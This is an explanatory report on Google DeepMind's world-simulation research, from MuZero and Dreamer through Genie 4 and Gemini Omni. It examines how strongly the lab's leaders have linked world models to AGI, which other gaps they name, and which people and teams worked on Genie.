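# Google DeepMind's world-simulation program and its place in the lab's AGI strategy

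## What is a world model, and what had Google built by the end of 2024?

Google DeepMind is Google's London-based artificial intelligence laboratory. Since late 2024 it has argued that models able to simulate the world are a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The lab calls this work world simulation. It involves generating whole environments, with images and sound, that respond to whoever acts in them. Its best-known results are the Genie models, which generate worlds to explore, and the Veo models, which generate video. Both draw on an older idea from control engineering and machine learning, the world model.

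A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an agent's actions. An agent is an AI system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes that prediction as a conditional probability:

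p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ₊₁ is the next observation (such as a camera image), aₜ is the action the agent takes now, and hₜ is the history of what it has observed and done. The expression gives the probability of each possible next observation, given that history and action.

Suppose a camera films a ball rolling along a table, and in the last two pictures the ball is 20 and then 22 centimetres from the left edge. The model needs a history because one picture would not show whether the ball was moving. Two pictures show it moving right at 2 centimetres per picture. If nobody touches the ball and friction is negligible, the next picture should show it at 24 centimetres. If the agent taps it leftward hard enough to change its velocity by 3 centimetres per picture, it should appear at 21. Because taps vary, a good model returns a spread of probabilities around each figure.

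The model is trained on many recorded histories, actions and next pictures. Training adjusts the network to give the recorded outcomes as high a probability as possible, so nobody has to supply equations of motion.

To predict further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the newest picture and predicts again. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, which means producing a sequence one piece at a time and basing each piece on those before it. Language models write text the same way. The method's weakness is that a small error can grow. Suppose the first prediction for the ball is 24.1 centimetres instead of 24. The ball now seems to be moving at 2.1 centimetres per picture, so the next predictions are 26.2 and 28.3 instead of 26 and 28. The error has tripled by the third prediction without any new mistake.

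### Three things that share the name

Zhu complains that the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous. In Google's own work, the term covers compact models inside agents, generators of environments, and the knowledge that large general models pick up in training. Success with one of these is weak evidence about the others.

A compact model inside an agent helps the agent choose actions, so it doesn't have to produce images. If the task is to keep the ball on the table, the model can ignore the table's colour. Designers therefore compress the history into a short list of numbers, zₜ, and train the model to predict the next list, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ). Zhu points out that a model that turns every history into the same list will predict the next one perfectly but be useless. The training therefore has to tie the numbers to the task or to the scene.

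*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program whose learned model predicts what it needs to choose moves. MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state. Given that state and a candidate move, it predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. From each state, it also estimates which moves are promising and how the game will end. It repeats these steps to search a tree of possible futures before it acts, using 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. The hidden state does not have to contain enough information to redraw the board.

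MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. In Go, the learned model worked as well as a perfect one even in searches of ten seconds, about a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari games, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate there.

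The first three Dreamer agents use a compact model for practice instead of search. They are reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial, error and reward. The agent acts and stores its experience, and the world model trains on that experience. The policy then practises on short sequences that the model generates, which are 15 or 16 steps long in the later versions. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow the end of each sequence. The model also learns to reconstruct the original images from its compressed numbers, which keeps those numbers informative.

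A world model reduces the amount of real experience an agent needs. In *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the first Dreamer averaged 823 points on 20 simulated control tasks after 5 million steps in the environment, while the best agent without a world model averaged 786 after 100 million. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) then reported human-level scores on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. Its world model had only 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and a single graphics processor could run 2,500 practice sequences at once.

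The third version came out as a preprint in January 2023, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and in the journal *Nature* two years later, as Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. With one set of settings it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It also collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples, which no earlier algorithm had done. Unlike MuZero, it does no searching when it acts, because the practice has already shaped the policy. (A fourth Dreamer, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), has a different design: a single transformer, the type of network behind language models, which learns entirely from recorded play.)

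A generator of environments, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, has to produce the picture itself because a person or a separate agent will be looking at it. The first Genie had 11 billion parameters, about 550 times as many as the Atari world model. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI*, class the Dreamer agents as "decision-coupled" and Genie as "general-purpose". They say that coupling a model to one task makes learning efficient, but the model generalises poorly beyond its training data. A general simulator, they say, covers far more ground, but its training objective is often poorly suited to control, and the resulting behaviour can be brittle. MuZero's record at Go is therefore weak evidence that an agent would learn anything in a Genie world, and separate evidence is needed.

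In its loosest sense, a world model is knowledge held implicitly in a large model such as Gemini, Google's family of models for text, images, audio and video. A chatbot can state that a ball pushed off a table will fall, though no part of it was built to simulate balls. Zhu explains that such knowledge could arise when the training data gives an observation, then an action, then the next observation, because a model that learns to continue the sequence is learning both a policy and a world model. Researchers have found signs of such internal representations in a language model trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. But a plausible continuation can be wrong, and Zhu cautions that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods.

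An ordinary video generator that takes no actions differs from all of these. It receives a prompt, perhaps with an opening image, and returns a clip. A user can ask in advance for a hand to tap the ball, but cannot decide to tap it halfway across the table. With a chatbot, by contrast, the user can at least describe one action, read the predicted result and then describe another. In the notation above, the action has dropped out and the generator estimates only p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ), where the history now consists of past frames. That amounts to an average over whatever people did in the training footage:

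p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = Σₐ p(a | hₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, a)

If somebody taps the ball back in half the clips and leaves it alone in the other half, the generator predicts 21 and 24 centimetres with equal probability. It may have learned a lot about how balls roll, but an agent cannot use it to find out what its own tap would do.

*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis et al., 2024) made the same distinction, based on training data and control. Earlier world models needed video with action labels and let users control every frame, while video models needed video with text and allowed control only over the clip as a whole. Genie learned from video alone but still accepted an action at every frame.

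### From game-playing to learned simulators

DeepMind started in 2010 and trained its AI systems on games from the beginning, first Atari, then Go with AlphaGo and StarCraft II with AlphaStar. Games let AI systems fail safely, pose varied problems, and make progress easy to measure. Google had a second leading AI group, the Brain team in Google Research, which sometimes worked with DeepMind; the first Dreamer paper had authors from both. On 20 April 2023 Google announced that it was combining the two groups as Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and backed by Google's computing resources. In a note to staff published the same day, Hassabis presented AGI as the eventual source of great social, economic and scientific change (Google DeepMind, 2023).

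Six months later, a team from Google DeepMind and three universities tried to train a simulator of the real world. *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents their model, UniSim. Their main difficulty was data. Internet images show many objects but little movement, while robot recordings include exact actions but are scarce. The team converted every kind of action into a common numerical form, so that one model could accept both "open the drawer" and a precise motor command. Panoramic scans contain no actions, so the team constructed actions such as "turn left" from the change in camera position.

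UniSim is a diffusion model, which makes images or video by removing noise in steps. During training, the computer blends a real piece of video o with random noise ε to give √(1−β)·o + √β·ε, where β sets the share of noise. The network learns to estimate ε from this blend, the preceding frames and the action. To generate video, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the estimated noise until a video of the action's consequences is left. The full model had 5.6 billion parameters and took 20 days to train on 512 of Google's AI chips.

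Yang and colleagues then used UniSim to train a policy for pushing coloured blocks around a table. Across 48 tasks, it succeeded in 81 percent of simulated attempts, against 58 percent for a policy that only copied demonstrations. On pointing tasks, the rates were 71 and 12 percent. These figures should be treated with some caution because the team judged success from videos that UniSim itself had generated, so a flaw in the simulator could make the policy look better than it was. The policy also completed tasks on a real robot with no further training, which is stronger evidence. This was transfer, which means using a skill learned in one environment in a new or real one, though UniSim's training data had covered this tabletop setting.

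UniSim worked from a few recent frames, so an apple put away in a drawer could be missing when the drawer opened again. Giving a tabletop robot the instruction "wash hands" could turn the simulated table into a sink.

UniSim returned a stretch of video for each action, whereas a game has to respond to the player at every frame. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, showed that a neural network could do this for DOOM, the 1993 shooting game. The researchers, from Google Research, Google DeepMind and Tel Aviv University, first trained an agent to play DOOM and recorded its play, including its clumsy early attempts. They then adapted Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, to produce the next frame from the previous 64 frames and key presses. The resulting model, GameNGen, ran at 20 frames per second on a single Google chip.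 Each frame took four noise-removal steps of 10 milliseconds each, plus 10 milliseconds to turn the compressed output into pixels.

Keeping the simulation stable was harder than making it fast. The network was trained on past frames from the real game, but during play it received its own output, so small errors piled up. Picture quality collapsed after 20 to 30 frames, even with the player standing still. Adding random noise to the past frames during training, and giving the network the noise level as an input, trained it to correct flawed frames. Play then stayed stable for minutes. Ten human raters who compared short clips of the game and the simulation identified the real game only 58 to 60 percent of the time. For clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

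Short clips are an easy test, however, and the researchers could often spot the simulation within seconds. GameNGen also had little more than three seconds of history to work from. It reproduced a game that programmers had already written, and it needed recordings of that game to learn from.

In February 2024, Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Genie 1, which turned a single image into a playable two-dimensional world. The lab's first SIMA agent followed in March and carried out plain-language instructions in various three-dimensional video games. Veo, which Google announced in May, generated video clips from text prompts. On 4 December, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that generated three-dimensional worlds from a single image. These worlds responded to keyboard and mouse input and stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of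 the examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds.

### The shortage of training environments

The lab said it built such worlds because agents lacked places to practise. An agent that learns by trial and error can learn only from the situations its environments contain, and those environments take people a long time to build. Valevski and colleagues note that in a conventional game, somebody has programmed or configured every rule for how the world changes and how it looks. Real kitchens and warehouses offer plenty of variety, but someone has to reset them after a mistake.

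Bruce and colleagues had already called the lack of rich and diverse environments one of the key limitations in reinforcement learning. Ten months later, Parker-Holder and colleagues identified the same problem for embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot or a character in a virtual world. They proposed replacing hand-built environments with "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds". They acknowledged that the research was at an early stage and that both the agents and the worlds needed much improvement, but they described Genie 2 as the path to training embodied agents safely and with the breadth that progress toward AGI requires.

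## What have Google DeepMind's leaders said world models have to do with AGI?

Hassabis and Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at the lab, both co-authored the Genie 2 announcement, so its sentence on AGI is a fair record of the leadership's view in December 2024. The announcement called the model "the path to solving a structural problem of training embodied agents safely". The problem was a shortage of varied environments for agents to practise in, which generated worlds were meant to relieve.

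On this argument, the world model is a training environment, and the finished AGI need not contain one. At other times, the lab's leaders have described the world model as the part of the AI system that lets it understand and plan. They use the same term for both ideas, and a statement that supports one often doesn't support the other.

### The statements of 2025

In January 2025 Google DeepMind began hiring for a new team to build models of the physical world. The lab wrote in its job advertisement, *Research Scientist / Engineer, World Modeling*, that "scaling pretraining on video and multimodal data is on the critical path" to AGI. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge, general collection of data. Multimodal data mixes text, images, sound and video. A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that determines its finishing date,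 so a delay to any of them delays the whole project.

Taken literally, that claim means AGI has to wait for this work. But the claim is about training on video, and a model can learn from video and still produce only text. The lab mentioned world models in the next sentence, saying they would be good for visual reasoning and simulation, planning for embodied agents, and real-time interactive entertainment. It also wanted people who "believe learning from data of the physical world is crucial to intelligence", which is again about the data. One of the listed duties was to study how to integrate world models with multimodal language models, and four months later Hassabis publicly described a version of that idea.

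Google DeepMind presented its plan to turn Gemini into a world model at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, on 20 May 2025. In Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, Hassabis wrote that the lab was trying to invent "the next big breakthroughs necessary for artificial general intelligence", and so was working to extend Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best multimodal model, into a world model. Such a model, he wrote, would "make plans and imagine new experiences by understanding and simulating aspects of the world", as the brain does. SiliconANGLE's *With a flurry of new model features, Google outlines plan to build* (2025) described the plan as the backdrop to a long list of product updates.

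Under this plan, Gemini itself would run the simulations, whereas the Genie 2 announcement had proposed that Genie 2 supply environments where another system could practise. Hassabis treated Genie 2 and the lab's Go and StarCraft agents as earlier steps in the same direction. He said the abilities were already emerging in Gemini's use of its knowledge and reasoning to represent and simulate natural environments, in Veo's deep understanding of intuitive physics, and in the capacity of Gemini Robotics, the lab's family of models for controlling robots, to teach a robot to grasp objects and adjust as it went.

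Hassabis called the change "a critical step" toward a universal AI assistant, meaning one that understands a person's situation and can plan and act on any device. He then described Project Astra, a research prototype with video understanding, screen sharing and memory, and Project Mariner, a set of agents that could handle up to ten tasks at once in a web browser, such as making bookings. Neither needs a generated world. Hassabis also gave no test for whether Gemini had become a world model, which makes the plan hard to check.

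On 5 August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) wrote in *Genie 3* that world models "are also a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", the phrase the lab has repeated most often, because they let agents train in an unlimited series of rich simulated environments. They also expected the technology "to play a critical role as we push toward AGI". Genie 3 was the lab's first world model to respond in real time, and the researchers had already set SIMA, the lab's instruction-following agent, to pursue goals inside its worlds.

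Shlomi Fruchter made much the same case to the news site TechCrunch. In an extract republished by Human Progress, the reporter wrote that Genie 3 had uses in education, gaming and design, but that Fruchter saw its real value in training agents for general-purpose tasks, "which he said is essential to reaching AGI". This most naturally means that training such agents is essential and that Genie 3 is a promising way to do it, not that Genie 3 itself is essential.

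Ball and Spencer, two members of the Genie 3 team, gave a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. In the abstract, *Genie 3*, they repeated the description of world models as "a key stepping stone along the path to AGI" and the argument about an unlimited curriculum.

### The statements of 2026

According to AI CERTs' *DeepMind Bets on World Models, Questions LLM Path to AGI*, Hassabis argued in a January 2026 CNBC interview that large language models alone cannot reach human-level intelligence, pointing to their lack of an internal world model of cause and effect and physical dynamics. This is the article's paraphrase, and it goes further than anything in his directly quoted words from later in the year.

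On 29 January the lab opened Project Genie, a prototype based on Genie 3, to US subscribers of Google's most expensive AI plan. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) wrote in *Project Genie* that "building AGI requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world", and that the lab had developed Genie 3 to meet this challenge. The stated requirement is for systems that can navigate the world, not for Genie 3 itself, which is the lab's chosen way of getting them.

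Hadsell made the most modest statement of the year at the AI Engineer Europe conference in London that spring, and did not claim that AGI depends on world models. Hadsell (2026), in *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini*, presented world models as one of three research directions that are not language models. The others were weather forecasting and embedding models, which turn text, pictures and sound into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. Hadsell, who helps run a group of about 1,200 scientists and engineers, said the lab had gradually moved from training the agent toward creating "an infinite environment" for it. The talk ended with possible uses in games and education, such as letting one player rewrite another player's world while they were in it.

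At Google I/O in May 2026, the company launched Gemini Omni, a Gemini model that can generate and edit video. According to Semafor, Hassabis said there that text-to-video models could be the key to general-purpose robotics and to AGI, because "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world". He said he could also imagine a system "planning with visuals, not in text tokens" (tokens are the fragments of words that language models process). As an early application, he said that Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was testing models that would give its cars a kind of imagination for dangerous situations.

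Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was then the lab's chief technology officer and took over the lab in August 2026, gave the fullest explanation of what "world model" now meant. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* records a conversation at the time of the conference between four leaders of the Gemini project and Logan Kilpatrick, a colleague who hosts a Google podcast. Kilpatrick had noticed that Google presented Omni in the "world model" part of its keynote, and he asked whether Omni used the Genie research or the label was just positioning.

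Kavukcuoglu did not answer the part of the question about Genie, but he defined world modelling. He said it means that "you truly understand dynamics, physics, and visuals", and that a model must also be able to simulate them. Simulation, he said, lets researchers check whether the model has understood correctly, and lets the model predict how a situation will unfold and base its decisions on the result. In the previous section's example of a ball on a table, a model that understands the scene can tell a user that the ball will fall, and if it can also simulate the scene, it can try a tap to the left and a tap to the right, compare the outcomes and choose.

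He considers Omni to be in a different category from its predecessors for this reason. The original Gemini mostly took in information and answered in text, while Veo turned text into video. Training the two abilities jointly produced what he called "a true world model". He hoped that a model with a better grasp of text would also model the world better, and he thought the team was seeing this with each new version, though he offered no measurements.

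Oriol Vinyals, who then co-led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, gave a longer interview to the investor Jacob Effron the day after the keynote. In the show notes, Unsupervised Learning's *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, the producers wrote of world models that Google "has uniquely bet on them as a path to AGI". Vinyals's own argument appears in 凤凰网科技's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview with a summary of its main points. He argued that language models have absorbed most of what people have written down, while images and video hold another kind of knowledge that AI has barely begun to extract. Visual data, he said, has yet to produce a leap like the one GPT models brought to text. He therefore sees understanding the world as the point of a world model, and better-looking video as secondary.

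Vinyals saw Omni as the beginning of a world that people can interact with, since a user can change the action, scene or state of a video by describing the change. That could eventually serve self-driving cars, robots and simulators. But he said that grasping, moving and pressing on things with the right force, guided by touch, remain extremely hard for AI models. He thought a world model would have to become much more precise about physical contact before it was of real use to a robot.

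In June, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Semafor's technology editor Reed Albergotti asked Hassabis whether the path to AGI ran through text-based models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can write software and find security flaws, or still needed a multimodal approach. Hassabis's answer, in the transcript *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026), was long and rather hedged. He said that the lab's habit was to "bet on multiple things and push them as hard as possible", and he listed Gemini and coding before Omni and Veo. He then said that a complete AGI would "need to be able to also understand the physical world", and that robotics and assistants on smart glasses would certainly need this.

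Albergotti replied that he would take that as a no. People have since cited the exchange as evidence that Hassabis doubts text and code can lead to AGI. The word "need" makes that a reasonable inference, but Hassabis never said the text-based route would fail, and in the same answer he told the audience that the lab was pushing hard on coding.

The latest statement dates from October. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the new model on the 27th in *Genie 4*, describing it as a real-time simulation with sound, more advanced physics and steering by Gemini models. On the model's page, also titled *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind again called being able to explore realistic worlds without limit "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". It added that training and testing agents in more lifelike environments brings their use in the physical world closer.

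### How much do these statements claim?

"World models matter for AGI" can mean at least four things, some much stronger than others. The table sorts the leaders' statements by the strongest claim their wording supports.

| Claim | Statements that support it |
|---|---|
| World models are useful for reaching AGI | Genie 2 (December 2024); Genie 3 (August 2025); the NeurIPS talk (2025); Project Genie (January 2026); Genie 4 (October 2026) |
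| AGI needs a world model of some kind | Hassabis at Google I/O and at Cannes (May and June 2026), if understanding the physical world counts as having a world model; the job advertisement (2025), on a generous reading |
| Gemini itself must become a world model | Hassabis's plan (May 2025), in part; Kavukcuoglu on Omni (May 2026), in part |
| AGI needs a separate simulator that generates video | None |

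The "stepping stone" sentences are the hardest to interpret. They show that the lab considers world models valuable, but leave open whether AGI could arrive without them. The definite article in "the path to AGI" suggests there is only one route, but the reason Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave is weaker. They said that world models let agents train in unlimited environments, and this reason would no longer hold if agents could get enough varied practice from real robots, conventional video games or office software.

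In his remarks at Google I/O and Cannes, Hassabis used the phrases "going to have to" and "need" to present an understanding of the physical world as necessary for AGI. But a large model can hold such understanding implicitly, without generating an environment. His claim also depends partly on how AGI is defined. At Cannes he spoke of a "full" AGI system and immediately turned to robots and smart glasses. Someone who defines AGI by intellectual tasks alone could accept everything he said about robots and still think that a system trained on text and code might qualify.

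The plan to turn Gemini into a world model falls between these positions. Hassabis connected it to the breakthroughs that AGI requires, but he used the word "critical" for the assistant. Kavukcuoglu came closer to saying that Gemini has to simulate, because he wanted it to base its decisions on simulated futures. However, he was explaining what a world model is, and he did not say that AGI was impossible without one or that the simulation had to consist of pictures. MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 game-playing program, chose its moves without generating pictures, by rolling forward a compressed internal state. Hassabis said only that he could imagine planning in images.

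The Decoder quotes a post in which Hassabis says "Building world models has always been the plan" for reaching AGI. He traced the idea back to his work at 17 on simulation games such as Theme Park. This is good evidence that he has long favoured the approach. Again, though, it doesn't show that he thinks AGI requires world models, because a lab can plan on one route without believing that no other would work.

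In these statements, no leader of the lab has said that AGI requires something like Genie. They describe understanding as necessary and Genie as useful. Reports that conflate these claims overstate the lab's position. TeamDay's *Demis Hassabis* (2025), for example, describes Hassabis as explaining "why world models are essential for AGI" in a podcast with the mathematician Hannah Fry, but "essential" is the summary writer's word.

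### What else did they say was missing?

In the same interviews, the lab's leaders named several other gaps between current systems and AGI, including a lack of consistency. Hassabis discussed Genie 3 and other topics on Kilpatrick's podcast in August 2025. AI Positive's *Decoding DeepMind's Vision* quotes him as saying that consistency was "one of the things that's missing". He thought an ordinary person should not be able to find a trivial flaw in an AGI so easily. In December, according to the transcript on Versolexis, Fry asked him how models can win medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make basic mistakes in school mathematics. He replied that this was probably "one of the key things" to fix and part of the reason AGI had not arrived.

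Hassabis was more specific in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz at Davos in January 2026. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) summarises his view that AGI is still one or two breakthroughs away. Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* quotes him as saying that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". This is a model's ability to go on acquiring knowledge and skills after its training has finished. Hassabis also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the amount of material a model can consider at once.

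Vinyals agreed about continual learning. According to 凤凰网科技, he said that many people would have called today's models AGI if they had seen them seven years earlier, and that the most important thing still missing was the ability to keep learning from real experience. He thought memory might be the next big advance after reasoning. He preferred to give each user something like a personal filing system that the model can consult, because training separate parameters for every person would be impractical at Google's scale.

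The Gemini leaders gave a similar list in their conversation with Kilpatrick. According to the Transcript Desk, the conversation included disappointment at the slow progress on continual learning and an estimate that people learn about a thousand times more efficiently than language models, since a person may hear a billion words in a lifetime and a model trains on trillions. Asked what the next year might bring, the group talked about self-learning and about agents that would improve parts of Gemini under researchers' guidance, but none of their predictions involved a better simulated world.

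Only some of these gaps overlap with world models. Planning overlaps almost completely, because Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu both wanted a world model so that Gemini could plan with it. Data efficiency may overlap too, since agents with a learned model, such as Dreamer, need far less real experience. Continual learning is a separate problem. An agent could practise in many generated kitchens and still forget, once it started work, where its owner keeps the plates. A simulator also would not by itself stop a model from failing at school algebra.

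Continual learning has at least as strong a claim as world models to be the lab's main unsolved problem, judging by how often its leaders raised it when asked what was missing. Hassabis told Albergotti that world models are one of several bets. They have drawn more attention partly because the lab has a product to show for them, Genie, and mentions AGI when it announces each new version.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026?

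Google DeepMind's case for Genie has hardly changed. In December 2024 the lab said that generated worlds would give agents the breadth that AGI requires, and in October 2026 it was still saying roughly that. If anything, the wording has become a little looser. In August 2025 the lab called "world models" a stepping stone to AGI and gave the reason in the same sentence. *Create your own worlds*, its earlier product page for Genie 3, described the possibility of exploring unlimited realistic environments as the stepping stone and mentioned AI agents directly afterwards. By Genie 4, the lab mentioned agents in a separate sentence and said it aimed to deploy them in the physical world.

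The larger change is the goal of having Gemini simulate the world in its own planning. The Genie 2 announcement contained nothing about a general model doing this. Hassabis made it an explicit goal from May 2025, and a year later Kavukcuoglu said that Omni had reached it, at least by his definition. The 2026 interviews are mostly about what Gemini can learn from video. In 2024 the whole argument was about training agents in generated worlds, which is now one application among several.

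Google DeepMind has also begun to combine its work on Genie and Gemini. It says Gemini Omni grounds Genie 4's simulation in how real things look and behave, while other Gemini models do the reasoning that helps keep the simulation coherent. The lab has also tried using the models together with robots. Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. This makes it harder to tell whether the lab regards Genie as a separate route to AGI or as an extension of Gemini.

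Kavukcuoglu's public appearances suggest that he gives more weight to agents and everyday usefulness. Google titled an earlier podcast with him, about Gemini 3, "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI". Its summary on Google's *Be in the know of what's next* listed following instructions, using other software tools, and working across languages and countries as the critical areas for Gemini. In early September 2026, *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) covered an interview with the lab's head about Gemini's move from answering questions to completing tasks. The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* was advertised as covering Google's AI strategy and the arrival of autonomous systems. Interviewers and publicists choose such themes, so they are weak evidence of a change in direction, and Genie 4 came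 out under his leadership with its sentence about AGI still in place.

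## Who works on world simulation at Google DeepMind?

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have said publicly how many people work on world simulation. The people it has named came from several groups, including researchers who train agents, the makers of the Veo video models and a start-up that Google bought in 2026. In January 2025 the lab also began recruiting a team specifically to simulate the physical world, but hardly any information about that team is public.

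### The team Tim Brooks set up

Tim Brooks co-led Sora, the video generator that OpenAI unveiled in February 2024. That October, The Decoder reported his move to Google DeepMind, where he said he would work on video generation and world simulators. Hassabis welcomed him with a post about making "the long-standing dream of a world simulator a reality". OpenAI was already describing Sora as a step toward AGI, an argument similar to Google DeepMind's, and The Decoder judged OpenAI to be ahead of Google in video.

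On 6 January 2025 Brooks announced on social media that he was hiring. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that the lab planned to make "massive generative models that simulate the world" and that this was his new team's mission. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s DeepMind is recruiting AI researchers to advance world model development* (2025) reports that he would lead the team.

His posts linked to job advertisements. The advertisement for research scientists and engineers, which contains the "critical path" claim, is also the fullest public description of the team's intended work. Google DeepMind wanted people to collect and label training data, "train world simulators at massive scale", make those simulators respond in real time, and study how to combine world models with multimodal language models.

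The advertisement also called for scaling laws for "physical intelligence". A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of smaller training runs, that predicts how much a model will improve with more data, parameters or computing power. A lab can use it to estimate what a very expensive model will be able to do before paying to train it. Brooks's team was to work out scaling laws for video. It was also to develop tests of how accurately a model reproduces physics, such as whether a dropped cup falls correctly, since measuring how good a video looks doesn't show this.

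Applicants were told to "embrace the bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that can exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. A world model built this way learns physics from footage instead of having it programmed in. The other technical interests fit the same approach and included distillation, in which a fast model learns to imitate a slow one, and networks that can take in extremely long sequences, which a simulator needs to remember a room the user left some time ago.

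The post was in Mountain View, California, and paid a base salary of $197,000 to $291,000. The team would "collaborate with and build on work from Gemini, Veo and Genie teams", so the lab evidently meant it to be separate from all three. It was also meant to take world models to "the highest levels of compute", which suggests that the lab planned something larger than the Genie 2 project of the month before.

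The listing came down from the jobs site Built In on 4 August 2025, a day before the lab announced Genie 3, though the timing may be a coincidence. Brooks left soon afterwards, after less than a year at Google DeepMind. TIME reported in October 2025 that he had been at Meta's Superintelligence Labs since September, according to his LinkedIn profile. Innovators Under 35's profile *Tim Brooks* (2025) still described him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind who was working toward a more far-reaching world model.

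There seems to be no public account of who joined Brooks's team, who took over from him or whether the team still exists. No paper or product seems to have come out under its name. The lab later reached some of the goals in the advertisement. Genie 3 responded in real time, and Gemini Omni brought video generation into a Gemini model. Members of Brooks's team may have worked on one or both.

The lab's publication rules could explain some of the silence. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026, *Fortune*) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the lab had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. A six-month embargo alone would not keep work from early 2025 unpublished until now, but tougher review might.

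The Genie credits don't show what Brooks's team did either. The lab thanked him in the general acknowledgments for Genie 2 and, along with many others, for "insights and support" on Genie 3. He isn't in the credits for Genie 4, which the lab announced more than a year after he started at Meta.

### The people behind Genie 2, 3 and 4

The lab announced each of these models on a web page that ends with acknowledgements, which are the best public evidence of who did the work. The table counts the people in the top group of each list. The Genie 2 and Genie 3 counts use the credits as they stood when the lab announced those models, and the Genie 4 count uses the credits on its model page.

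| Model | How the lab described the top group | People | Also in the previous model's top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | Leaders and "key contributions" | 12 | Not counted |
| Genie 3 (August 2025) | "Key research and engineering contributions" | 23 | 8 |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | "Core contributions" | 92 | 16 |

Genie began among researchers who trained agents. Jack Parker-Holder, who led Genie 2, said in a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that the project started in 2022, when a shortage of varied environments gave him and his colleagues the "crazy idea" of training a model to generate them. He is a member of the lab's Open-Endedness Team, according to TWIML's *Jack Parker-Holder*. Open-endedness is the study of systems that keep producing new things to learn, so an unlimited supply of worlds was a natural goal for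 the team.

The Genie 2 credits reflect that origin. They list 12 people in the top group, three who made smaller contributions, and 11 from two agent teams, with seven from the Generalist Agents team, led by Vlad Mnih, and four from the SIMA team.

Genie 3 brought the project together with the lab's work on video generation. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that Genie 2's picture quality was below that of existing video models and that its worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. He therefore teamed up with Shlomi Fruchter, who had co-led Veo 2 and helped create GameNGen, the neural simulation of DOOM. Eight of Genie 3's 23 main contributors had been in the top group for Genie 2. Fruchter had advised on Genie 2, and three others had appeared in its general thanks. The remaining 11 were new to the credits. Some of them probably came from video work, as Fruchter did, but he and Parker-Holder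 did not say which teams the contributors came from. The SIMA researchers had a smaller part this time, and the lab thanked them for access to a recent version of their agent.

The list for Genie 4 is four times as long. Most of it is roughly alphabetical, but the first seven people are listed out of order and were probably the leaders: Hang Qi, Diego Rivas, Aleksander Hołyński, Inbar Mosseri, Parker-Holder, Fruchter and Tejas Kulkarni. Qi and Rivas also signed the announcement with Raia Hadsell.

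Kulkarni, one of the people at the head of the Genie 4 list, returned to the lab through an acquisition. He had worked at DeepMind before co-founding Common Sense Machines, a Massachusetts start-up of about a dozen people that turned flat images into three-dimensional objects. Google bought the company in January 2026. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals*, citing The Information, reports that its team was joining Google DeepMind. Investors had last valued the start-up at $15 million, which is small by the standards of AI deals.

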